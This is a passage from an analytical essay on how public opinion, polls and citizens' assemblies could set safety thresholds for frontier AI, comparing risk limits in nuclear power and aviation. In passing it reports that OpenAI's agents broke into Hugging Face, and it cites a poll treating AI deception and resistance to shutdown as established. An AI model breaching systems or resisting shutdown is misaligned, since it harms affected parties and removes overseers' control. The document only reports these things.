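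Some public deliberations have dealt with AI law instead of company policy. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's Consumer AI Act, whose rules legislators could change. The act covers algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan, but not systems that might help build a biological weapon. In Canada, the Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a digital services regulator and more transparency about algorithmic decisions. These recommendations do not directly address how fast frontier AI should develop.

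### Assemblies chosen from the whole world

The Global Assembly of 2021 is a better model for a worldwide consultation. It asked 100 people how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way. Like catastrophic AI risk, climate change affects people who had little part in causing it. A lottery first picked 100 locations, and a local organisation at each one found several candidates, for example by knocking on doors or talking to people in the street. A second lottery then chose the 100 members from these candidates, so that together they roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and attitude to climate change.

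The first lottery selected locations, and the second selected people in those locations to invite. Without the second, the local organisations might have picked people they knew or people already interested in the subject. The second lottery could only partly correct for this, because candidates still had to agree when a stranger asked for weeks of their time.

The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with help from interpreters. In November 2021 they presented a declaration at COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, and they kept working until December. The governments at the conference had no duty to adopt the declaration or even answer it.

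*Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a successor that was meant to be permanent. The assembly launched in New York in September 2024, alongside a United Nations summit, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Its first subject was again the climate, in preparation for COP30, the 2025 conference in Brazil. When the paper was written, in March 2025, the plan was for the assembly to start deliberating on AI in early 2026.

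Patel and Wilson have a stake in the proposal, since Patel directs the assembly and Wilson runs Iswe, an organisation that helped develop the idea. But they recognise the main weakness of earlier experiments, which is that few had a plan for influencing the companies and states with power over AI. The options paper behind their proposal therefore recommends "institutional docking", a formal link between the assembly and an institution that can act on its conclusions. Without such a link, an assembly on AI risk would be in the same position as the one in Glasgow, even if its organisers ran the lottery carefully.

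### Polls on the pace of AI

Pollsters have asked a simple form of the question that the companies avoided. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked American adults how fast AI is advancing. According to Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure.

The result was similar in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and OpenAI had paused some of its training. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Only about 1% gave none of these answers. Some of the people who told Pew they were unsure might have chosen one of them in this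 poll, so the two polls are poor evidence about whether opinion changed during the summer.

The concern crosses party lines. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. The party gap was wider in the Associated Press poll, where about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said "too fast". A similarly small share of people in both polls wanted AI to speed up.

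People who say that AI is developing too fast may want different responses, such as a law, a voluntary delay or more help for workers who lose their jobs. When the same poll asked about government priorities, about eight in ten people considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting American workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. People could call all these goals important without saying which they would give up if two of them conflicted.

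CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. The two views are consistent, but neither would give a regulator a numerical threshold to enforce.

Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports a November 2026 online survey that asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were "rather justified or rather exaggerated". About 59% thought the fears were justified and 31% thought they were exaggerated. Russians over 60 were the most worried and those under 30 the least. In the United States, by contrast, people under 30 expressed more concern about the speed of AI than people over 60.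 The Russian question was about whether a fear is reasonable and the American one about whether development is too fast, but the difference is still a reason not to treat American opinion as the world's.

### Polls on prohibiting superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the best-known poll on prohibiting superintelligence alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The institute paid for the poll and campaigns for a prohibition.

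Respondents to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description mentioned the ability to make scientific discoveries and design better AI systems. Respondents also read that many researchers expected a rapid transition to superhuman AI once AI reached the level of human experts. Finally, they read that supporters of developing it promised "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks". The description is reasonably balanced for its length, though respondents who had never heard of the subject had only those few lines to rely on.

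The headline figure of 64% combines two answers, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately. About 30% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, and a further 34% said that it should be developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Both groups oppose developing it now, but if scientists one day declared a system safe, only the first group would still object, and there would no longer be a 64% majority for holding back.

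Another 16% were ambivalent, and a further 16% wanted development to continue, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development, including people who were ambivalent and people who were content to leave development to normal business processes.

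The same poll asked about policies one at a time. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% an "immediate pause" until the technology was proven safe. These figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% supported both. These people may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. But regulation "like software" was more popular than the pause, and governments regulate most software very lightly, so some respondents were probably approving of anything that sounded responsible.

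Support for slowing down was much lower when people had to choose among several measures. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and asked them to choose the three measures that would best ensure that AI developed in humanity's interest. Only 27% chose slowing development for safety. The most popular measures were holding companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). Anthropic has an interest in finding low support for a slowdown, and the institute in finding high support, but the gap between 64% and 27% need not reflect bias on either side. People could support a pause in the institute's survey without giving anything up, whereas in Anthropic's they had to choose a slowdown over other measures.

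Opposition to superintelligence has continued since then. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported just before the American midterm elections that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. These voters do not necessarily support a prohibition, because some might accept a superintelligence that a government built.

### Polled and deliberated opinion

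An ordinary poll estimates what a population thinks now, including people who have never considered the question. A deliberative poll estimates what the same population would think if everyone had time to learn about the subject and discuss it. Ordinary polls are better evidence of what voters would support tomorrow, but deliberative polls are more useful for setting a safety threshold, because a threshold involves trade-offs that few people have had reason to think through.

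It is hard to predict which way more information would move opinion on AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do and compared their scores with their attitudes. Among the highest scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. This gap may not show that informed people are more cautious, because the test treated "AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown" as correct, so anyone who believed the worrying reports scored higher. Respondents who called themselves advanced or expert users were among the most open to unrestricted development. Better-informed respondents were also more enthusiastic about some of the benefits, such as curing diseases.

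Meta's 2023 forum moved opinion slightly in the other direction. Before the event, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact, and afterwards 54.4% did, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. That is a net gain of about 18 people. The participants discussed chatbots at an event hosted by a company that makes them, so the result is weak evidence of how people would feel after a weekend spent discussing biological weapons and loss of control.

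Participants' views could also change between the first and last surveys because of the news rather than the discussion. Stanford's deliberation on the Colorado law addressed this by comparing participants with control groups. If an AI company had announced a security breach that week, both participants and controls would have heard about it, so any difference between them would be better evidence of the effect of deliberation.

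A deliberative assembly has fewer people than a large survey, so its votes are a less precise measure of public opinion. The margin of error is about two percentage points for a random sample of 2,000 people, but about seven for a sample of 202. If an assembly of 202 split 53 to 47 over a threshold, that would be weak evidence of what a majority of the country would decide after the same discussion. An 80 to 20 split would be much stronger evidence, as would reasons that people outside the assembly found convincing.

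Briefing materials can also sway an assembly, much as the wording of a question can sway a poll. A loaded poll question is a single sentence that critics can read and object to, whereas the organisers of an assembly choose the documents, the speakers and their order. A panel on the pace of AI that began with Amodei's hope of curing most diseases within ten years might reach a different view from one that began with the attack on Hugging Face, even if both eventually heard the same evidence.

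## Whether a few hundred people can speak for everyone else

Even with balanced briefing materials, a global assembly on AI will exclude almost everyone. Its supporters think that choosing members by lottery can make up for this. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly* (2024), an announcement for a workshop in Oxford, suggests that a permanent assembly chosen this way could give citizens a "sustainable and legitimate voice" in global governance. But voters cannot elect or remove the members of such an assembly. If it told developers to slow down, a few hundred people would be making that decision for 8.3 billion.

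### Deferring to strangers

The philosopher Cristina Lafont develops this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She thinks people govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws they live under, so those who want a law have to persuade the others with reasons. An assembly with the power to decide skips this persuasion and expects everyone else to defer blindly.

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made after considering the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who follows the advice of an organisation that shares her values does not, even if she knows nothing about training AI models.

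Lafont argues that agreeing to the assembly in advance and keeping the right to abolish it would not make it democratic, because people can freely choose to defer blindly. If such consent were enough, she says, citizens who handed all decisions to a dictator would be living in a democracy as long as they could later change their minds. A global assembly would lack even this consent, because nobody has asked the world's people whether they want one.

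Lafont also doubts that bypassing the public works for long. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) discusses Pettit's proposal to let a commission of experts and ordinary people oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians cannot exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that European countries are safe from the return of the death penalty because most of their citizens have firmly rejected it, and no commission could do that for them. Similarly, if an assembly slowed AI development without persuading the public, a politician who promised faster cures might easily reverse its decision.

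This argument also applies to AI companies. A farmer in Malawi has no more reason to expect a Californian company's safety threshold to match her values than to expect an assembly's to. But the assembly does not gain the right to decide for her just because companies lack it.

### Landemore's replies

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore proposes giving assemblies chosen by lottery the power to make laws. One of her arguments is that elections favour people who are rich, well connected or charismatic, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance.

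An equal chance of selection shows that the process is fair, but not that the people selected have a right to rule. A lottery to choose a world dictator would also give everyone an equal chance. At a global scale, the chance is also tiny. It is one in 83 million with 100 seats, and would be about one in 1.4 million even if 100 new members served every year for 60 years.

Another argument is that an assembly's members resemble the population, so they are likely to reach the conclusions other people would have reached. Lafont agrees that outsiders can reasonably trust the members to look for what is best for everyone, because they are ordinary people without a political career to protect. But she denies that outsiders can trust the members to share their values, because a sample that mirrors a divided population contains both sides. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty cannot also trust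 the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. An outsider would have to check which side the assembly's majority had taken, and would then be relying on their own judgement.

Deliberation weakens the resemblance further, because members study the subject and often change their minds, while people outside the assembly have not changed theirs. Lafont thinks supporters therefore have to choose between valuing the assembly for its better-informed judgements and valuing it for how closely its views resemble the public's. If they value the judgements, they need to explain why members should resemble the population at all, since experts might do better still. If they value the resemblance, it is accurate only before deliberation starts.

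Lafont's argument about the majority goes too far, however. Suppose that an assembly mirrors the population and splits 70 to 30 in favour of a pause. An outsider who doesn't know which side she would have joined has a 70% chance of agreeing with the majority after the same deliberation. Lafont accepts that deference isn't blind in a similar case from Goodin, where a citizen defers to majorities because of a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule maximises her chance of getting what she wants.

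Most people have some reason to trust an assembly that resembles the public, but people who know they are usually outvoted have very little. For example, a member of a small religious community that opposes human-like machines, whatever the safeguards, can expect to be in the outvoted 30%.

Lafont also discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, in which people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they saw its members as like them. Respondents wanted the assembly to include people from the opposing camp too. Lafont points out that this is evidence only of perceived legitimacy.

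Landemore's strongest reply is that people outside the assembly can correct it. Her proposal would let citizens put subjects on its agenda, contribute ideas online and vote in referendums on central issues. In a symposium on her book, she told her critics that mass referendums were "required for the legitimacy of the whole system". Referendums would meet much of Lafont's objection, because everyone could accept or reject the result. But by requiring them, Landemore also concedes that a lottery is not enough by itself. This is a serious difficulty for a global assembly, because no institution can hold a worldwide referendum.

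In the same symposium, the legal scholar Ethan Leib asked how having to answer other people's arguments could replace voters' power to remove a representative. He recommended borrowing from juries, whose members take an oath and work under a judge's supervision. He noted that about 35% of the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on climate said they spoke only for themselves, and just 22 claimed to speak for the public. An oath might give members of a global assembly a clearer idea of whom they serve.

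### Whom a lottery misses

Even a perfectly fair lottery can leave out large groups. If a group makes up a share *p* of humanity and organisers draw *n* members at random, the chance that the group has no member is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an assembly of 100 people is drawn at random from all of humanity, the chance that it includes nobody from a particular group making up 1% of the population, or about 83 million people, is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If we divided humanity into 100 groups of this size, about 37 of them would typically have no member in the assembly.

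| Members | Chance of no member from a group of 83 million | Chance of no member from a group of 8.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% |

A somewhat larger assembly will almost always include someone from a group that makes up 1% of the world's population, but even one with 1,000 members will often leave out a group of 8.3 million people (0.1%), which is more than the population of Denmark.

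Organisers can also use stratified selection, in which they divide the population into groups and draw a set number of members from each. This guarantees each group a member, but one person cannot show how opinion within a group is divided. If 60% of a group's 83 million people favour a pause and 40% oppose it, there is a 40% chance that the group's only member opposes it.

Stratification also works only for the traits that organisers choose. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education and ten regions make 240 combinations, too many for 100 seats, so organisers usually match each trait separately. An assembly could then have the right numbers of women and rural people even if every rural member were a man.

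The calculation assumes that everyone accepts the invitation, but most people refuse. The political scientist Christopher Achen pointed out in the symposium that about 80% of those invited to Iceland's assembly declined, as did well over 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, well-educated people held more than twice their proportionate share of seats. If members of a 1% group are half as likely as others to accept, the chance that an assembly of 100 has none of them rises from 37% to about 60%.

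Landemore replied that quotas, payment and childcare reduce these distortions, and that elected parliaments are much less representative. Both points are fair, but quotas are hard to reconcile with her argument from equal chances. Suppose that graduates and non-graduates are equally numerous, that 10% of graduates and 2% of non-graduates accept, and that each group gets half the seats. A non-graduate who accepts is then five times as likely to be selected as a graduate who accepts. Organisers have to choose between giving volunteers equal chances and making the assembly resemble the population.

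### A consultation in three tiers

In her August 2026 essay, Landemore proposes a way to involve many more people. She is responding to a July statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare for much more powerful AI. She objects that the statement mentioned society only as a beneficiary. Her ideal is a series of in-person deliberations around the world, ending in a global citizens' assembly, but she fears there may not be time, so she suggests three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before.

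The process would start with a consultation through AI platforms. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and Gemini and Meta AI have about as many. The chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI. The results could show where regions disagree, for instance if Europeans put more weight on privacy and Africans more on development.

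People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. Participants could replace the draft's recommendations and correct the reasons the models gave for them.

Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, would use their results to approve, amend or replace the earlier text. If AI developed too quickly for this last tier, the earlier text would at least be available as a draft.

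In a paper on digital technology, Landemore describes the dilemma behind these designs, which is that deliberation in small groups risks becoming elitist, while participation by millions of people usually leaves little room for real discussion. The tiers start with participation and move to deliberation later.

One advantage of the consultation over a lottery is that people can choose to take part. The classicist Daniela Cammack argued in Mansbridge's symposium that unless people could have joined in, we can't infer from their absence that they are content to let others decide. Many people with a chatbot account could join in, but the 2.2 billion people who are offline could not.

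A very large number of answers would not make the consultation representative. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted that Alf Landon would win the presidency, but Franklin Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states. People who use chatbots and volunteer their opinions about AI may differ from everyone else in equally misleading ways. If so, collecting a billion of their answers would make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

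Referendums could correct this, but Lafont warns that combining them with assemblies could exaggerate public support. Suppose that 65% of voters would support a proposal on its merits, and that others with no opinion follow the assembly's recommendation to support it. The vote in favor might then reach 80%, making the proposal's opponents look weaker than they are.

Landemore expects the final text to be non-binding, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but no court can enforce. However, she suggests that states that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. These penalties go well beyond damage to a state's reputation and would fall partly on people who had never approved the text, so they would need a stronger claim to legitimacy than a declaration does.

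### The comparison with early constitutions

Landemore admits that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy", because chatbot users may not represent humanity. She thinks this is tolerable because most early democratic constitutions excluded women, yet later generations kept them and gradually corrected the exclusion.

The comparison shows that an institution with an unjust beginning can become more legitimate, but not that it was legitimate from the start or that the people it excluded had to accept its decisions in the meantime. The United States Constitution took effect in 1789 but did not guarantee women the vote until 1920, and women won that amendment by campaigning against the existing rules.

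First drafts can also be hard to change. The American founders gave each state an equal vote in the Senate and provided that no state could lose it without its consent. More than two centuries later, a voter in Wyoming still has far more influence over the Senate than a voter in California. If chatbot users wrote the first version of an AI constitution, people who joined later might similarly be left arguing about amendments to a text that suited others.

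Landemore can reply that her draft would be explicitly temporary, whereas the American founders meant theirs to last. She can also point out that, for now, companies would otherwise decide with even less public involvement. These are good reasons to hold the consultation and to make developers respond to it.

These are weaker reasons to let an unrepresentative consultation set a safety threshold. People could correct the exclusion of women because the country survived long enough. If the consultation approved a threshold that was too loose and caused a catastrophe, nobody might be left to correct it. A threshold that was too strict would be easier to change. Limited legitimacy is therefore most tolerable for a short suspension with a fixed end date, and least tolerable for permission to take an irreversible risk.

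### Control by the convenor

Whoever organises a consultation can shape its result before anyone votes, most of all by choosing the question. "How should we release this model safely?" assumes that the company will release it, while "Should we release this model?" lets people say no. An assembly asked only the first question might make 20 sensible recommendations without ever discussing whether the risk is acceptable.

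The convenor also chooses the design. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (Davies) uses interviews and workshops held in mid-2024 to develop several options for involving the public in decisions on AI. This variety is useful, but a company choosing among designs may prefer one that reports to its product team over one that reports to a regulator. It can also invite only speakers who work on improving AI systems, so that members hear little of the case for not building a model at all.

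When thousands or millions of people answer, someone also has to summarise what they wrote. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. A summary written by such a model might present a widespread religious objection as a minor concern.

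Landemore suggests having several models debate the summary, which would leave a record of their disagreements. She acknowledges that a few companies would still control all the models. Publishing the answers with names removed would be a stronger check, because independent researchers could summarise them again and compare the results. Participants could also say whether the summary reflected their views.

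A more cynical possibility is that the convenor has already decided and wants the public to share the blame. Achen makes this charge about Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion. He argues that polls showed most voters already supported both changes by the time of the referendums, and that politicians used the assemblies to avoid responsibility for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore replies that the assemblies made a difference if politicians lacked the courage to act without them.

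Both accounts could be true. Ireland's voters still had the final say, which limited the harm done by the politicians' motives. Users of an AI model have no such vote. A developer can set a release date, ask people how the model should introduce itself, and then advertise its public consultation, even though no answer could have changed the decision to release.

The share of recommendations that authorities accept is a poor test of whether a few hundred people can speak for everyone else. Landemore cites OECD figures showing that public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of 55 cases. Achen counts laws instead, and finds that the Irish assemblies' proposals on marriage, abortion and abolishing a disused blasphemy clause had passed, but none of their 50 other proposals had. Authorities can accept a recommendation without turning it into law. They can also get a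 high acceptance rate by asking only questions whose answers they expect to like.

Lafont instead supports assemblies that citizens start themselves, on subjects they choose, which would reduce the convenor's control. Parliament would have to consider their recommendations. She also thinks minorities could use assemblies to challenge an established majority. Campaigners for a pause, for example, could show that a representative sample had come to agree with them after hearing both sides. Others would not have to defer to that sample, but they would have a reason to look at the evidence again. The Flemish Parliament voted down a bill for citizens' assemblies of this kind, even though, according to Lafont, conditions there were close to ideal. She expects politicians elsewhere to be just as unwilling to share power.

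### How much power changes hands

The Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues can be used to judge whether a consultation gives the public any power. They modelled its six levels on the automation levels for self-driving cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. The company can reject the public's decision up to level 2, but not from level 3 onwards.

The level depends on the decision as well as the organisation. A company could let the public draft its policy on releasing models (level 2) while giving the public binding and regular control over how its chatbot behaves (level 4). Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision seriously affects outsiders who cannot easily avoid the effects. One of their examples is the choice of safety thresholds that a model must meet before release.

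They place Anthropic's 2023 exercise, in which Americans wrote principles for a chatbot, at level 1. The company merged and slightly reworded the principles, and decided afterwards which to use in its product. If it had set rules in advance for merging, changing and rejecting principles, the exercise could have reached level 2. A binding promise to adopt the result could have raised it to level 3.

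Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about content on its platforms, scores higher. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta and happen regularly, so Ovadya and colleagues place them at level 4. Its advice on Meta's general policies is not binding and is at level 1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, however. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they only reach level 1.

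The framework therefore assesses a process's quality separately from its power. The quality questions include whether participants are representative and well informed, whether outsiders can verify what happened, and whether the process can withstand manipulation.

At level 4, OpenAI could have promised a binding public process whenever a model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as GPT-6.2 Astra did before its release in November. The company would no longer have controlled the timing, but its staff would still have judged whether a model met the threshold.

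## How a public judgement becomes a safety threshold

A citizens' assembly might conclude that AI developers should impose no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, but a developer cannot test a model against that conclusion directly. The organisers first have to find out how much risk each member tolerates and combine the answers. They then have to specify the harm, its probability and the period, which gives a risk threshold. Experts use a risk model, an account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, to derive capability thresholds from the risk threshold. Finally, developers need a rule for what they must do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Any of these steps can alter the public's judgement, even if nobody intends it.

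### What people do and what they say

One way to measure risk tolerance is to look at the dangers people already live with. The engineer Chauncey Starr did this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), comparing the death rates of activities such as skiing, hunting and using electric power with estimates of what people gained from them. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that the risk people accept grows with about the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

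Most people had no choice about frontier AI, which is a reason for a risk limit 1,000 times stricter than the one for skiing. But if a developer could show that AI was ten times as beneficial as skiing, the cube rule would allow 1,000 times the risk and cancel the difference.

People may also live with a danger only because they do not know about it or have no alternative, like someone who drives to work because no bus runs near her home.

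In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each ought to be. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people approve of the risks they live with. They saw little connection between an activity's risks and its benefits, but would have accepted higher risks for greater benefits. However, 76 people from one organisation cannot show what level of risk the public would choose.

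Stated preferences are less reliable for very small probabilities, which people find hard to tell apart. A 1999 review of surveys by James Hammitt and John Graham found that people often offered to pay hardly any more for a much larger reduction in risk. An assembly member might say "1 in 100,000" or "1 in a million" almost at random, yet the difference could decide whether a company may release a model.

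Comparisons with familiar dangers may help. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written for the general public by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a scale of annual risks of death. The risk is about 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend, 1 in 10,000 for traffic accidents, 1 in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million for lightning. But HSE warns that people may feel differently about two hazards that are equally likely to kill them. People seem more willing to tolerate the risk of sudden death from electricity at home, which killed about 40 people a year, than a more insidious danger such as poisoning.

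Organisers can also check whether answers are consistent by asking about the same risk over different periods. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. Members who accept the first figure and reject the second need more time to think before anyone writes their answer into a rule.

### Combining seven different answers

Suppose the world's people fall into seven groups of equal size, each with a different view of the highest annual chance of catastrophe worth accepting for AI's benefits. One group accepts none. The others accept up to 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

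| Rule for combining the answers | Threshold (chance per year) | Groups facing more risk than they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Every group has a veto | 0 | None |
| Six of the seven groups must accept | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Five of the seven groups must accept | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) | 3 |
| Mean | 1 in 63 (about 0.016) | 6 |

The mean is the worst of these rules, because the most tolerant group accounts for 90% of the total. If that group exaggerated by claiming to accept a 1 in 2 chance, the mean would rise to about 0.073, while the median would stay the same. A veto protects everyone from a risk they reject, but it lets one of the seven groups stop frontier AI for the rest.

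The median has a stronger democratic justification. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median position wins every pairwise vote if the options lie along a single line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In the example, four of the seven groups would vote against tightening the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and four would vote against loosening it to 1 in 1,000.

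This requires each group's tolerance to be its favourite threshold as well as its maximum. That assumption is reasonable if people think a stricter limit would deprive them of benefits worth having. It fails for someone who most wants a complete ban but would prefer a loose limit to a moderate one if other countries are going to build AI anyway. The median also exposes three groups, about 3.6 billion people, to more danger than they accept. Hansson's right against imposed risk would support one of the stricter rules in the table, or compensation for the people outvoted.

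The median's advantage can disappear when people also vote on the speed of development. Suppose there are three equal groups, and a rule can also require companies to wait between model generations. The cautious group wants a threshold of 1 in a million and no wait, because it trusts the tests. The bold group wants 1 in 100 and no wait. The gradual group wants 1 in 10,000 and a four-year wait, to give society time to adapt. Each group cares as much about a tenfold change in the threshold as about a year of waiting. The table shows the straight-line distance from each proposal to each group's favourite, so a lower number is better.

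| Proposal | Cautious | Bold | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 and no wait | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 and a one-year wait | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 and a two-year wait | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The one-year proposal beats having no wait, because the cautious and gradual groups prefer it. The two-year proposal beats the one-year proposal with votes from the bold and gradual groups. But having no wait beats the two-year proposal, because the cautious and bold groups prefer it, so each option loses to one of the others.

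When the options lie on a line, a majority opposes any move away from the median. With two dimensions, a majority would usually welcome some change, whatever the starting point. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, when no package beats all the others, a series of majority votes can generally lead from any package to any other. This gives power to whoever sets the agenda. In the example, if two proposals compete and the winner faces the third, the third always wins.

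An assembly could avoid the cycle by voting on the threshold and the wait separately. It would then choose the median answer to each question, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and no wait, although two of the three groups would prefer the one-year proposal. Organisers should therefore set the voting procedure before they know what members think, and publish the votes on every pair of proposals.

### Where the existing limits came from

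Regulators in other industries have seldom asked the public to set a numerical limit on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found three main ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk: looking at what people accept in daily life, weighing costs against benefits, and copying the level used in another industry, which most regulators appear to have done.

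Britain's nuclear limits began with a public inquiry. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, reported in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. But he thought the public had too little information to understand how Britain regulated nuclear safety. On his recommendation, HSE published its 1988 paper so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

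HSE based its figures largely on existing risks. It estimated that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It reasoned that any single large plant should expose members of the public to at most a tenth of this, or 1 in 10,000, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in traffic. HSE set the lower limit at 1 in a million, about the risk of electrocution at home, because people do not change their behaviour over a danger that small.

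Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", spending money on safety until further spending would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. HSE calls such risks "tolerable" rather than "acceptable", meaning that people live with them for a benefit and trust someone to keep them under control, but are not content to leave them as they are.

The paper came out on 4 February as a contribution to public discussion, but by late July only 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. A second inquiry, into plans for a power station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, had more effect. Michael Barnes, who examined the plans, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living near the station. In its 1992 revision, HSE adopted this as the benchmark for new nuclear stations and kept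 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general.

HSE wrote that judgements about tolerable risk were not "matters for experts alone", and it left it to Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks. But no representative group chose the numbers. The public's influence came through two inquiries, a small consultation and the risks that workers and drivers already faced. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which later took over nuclear safety from HSE, still applies the tolerability framework.

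In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work on safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It held workshops for invited participants and asked for public comments before adopting the final version in 1986. Under these goals, a nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from other causes. At the death rates of the time, these limits were about 1 in 2 million a year for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer.

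Engineers cannot easily check a reactor against a cancer rate, so American regulators also use limits on events inside the plant. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators must keep the chance of damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 a year and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. Like capability thresholds in AI, these limits replace a measure of harm to people with something engineers can assess.

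The public influenced aviation's best-known safety limit only indirectly, by continuing to fly at the accident rate from which engineers derived it. Under American guidance from 1988, which Koessler and colleagues quote, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Engineers assumed there were 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

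### Why the limits transfer badly to AI

The British limit protects the people most at risk from a single plant. If 1,000 people near a power station each faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, we would expect one death every ten years. If all 8.3 billion people faced the same risk from AI, we would expect 830,000 deaths a year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million would mean 8,300.

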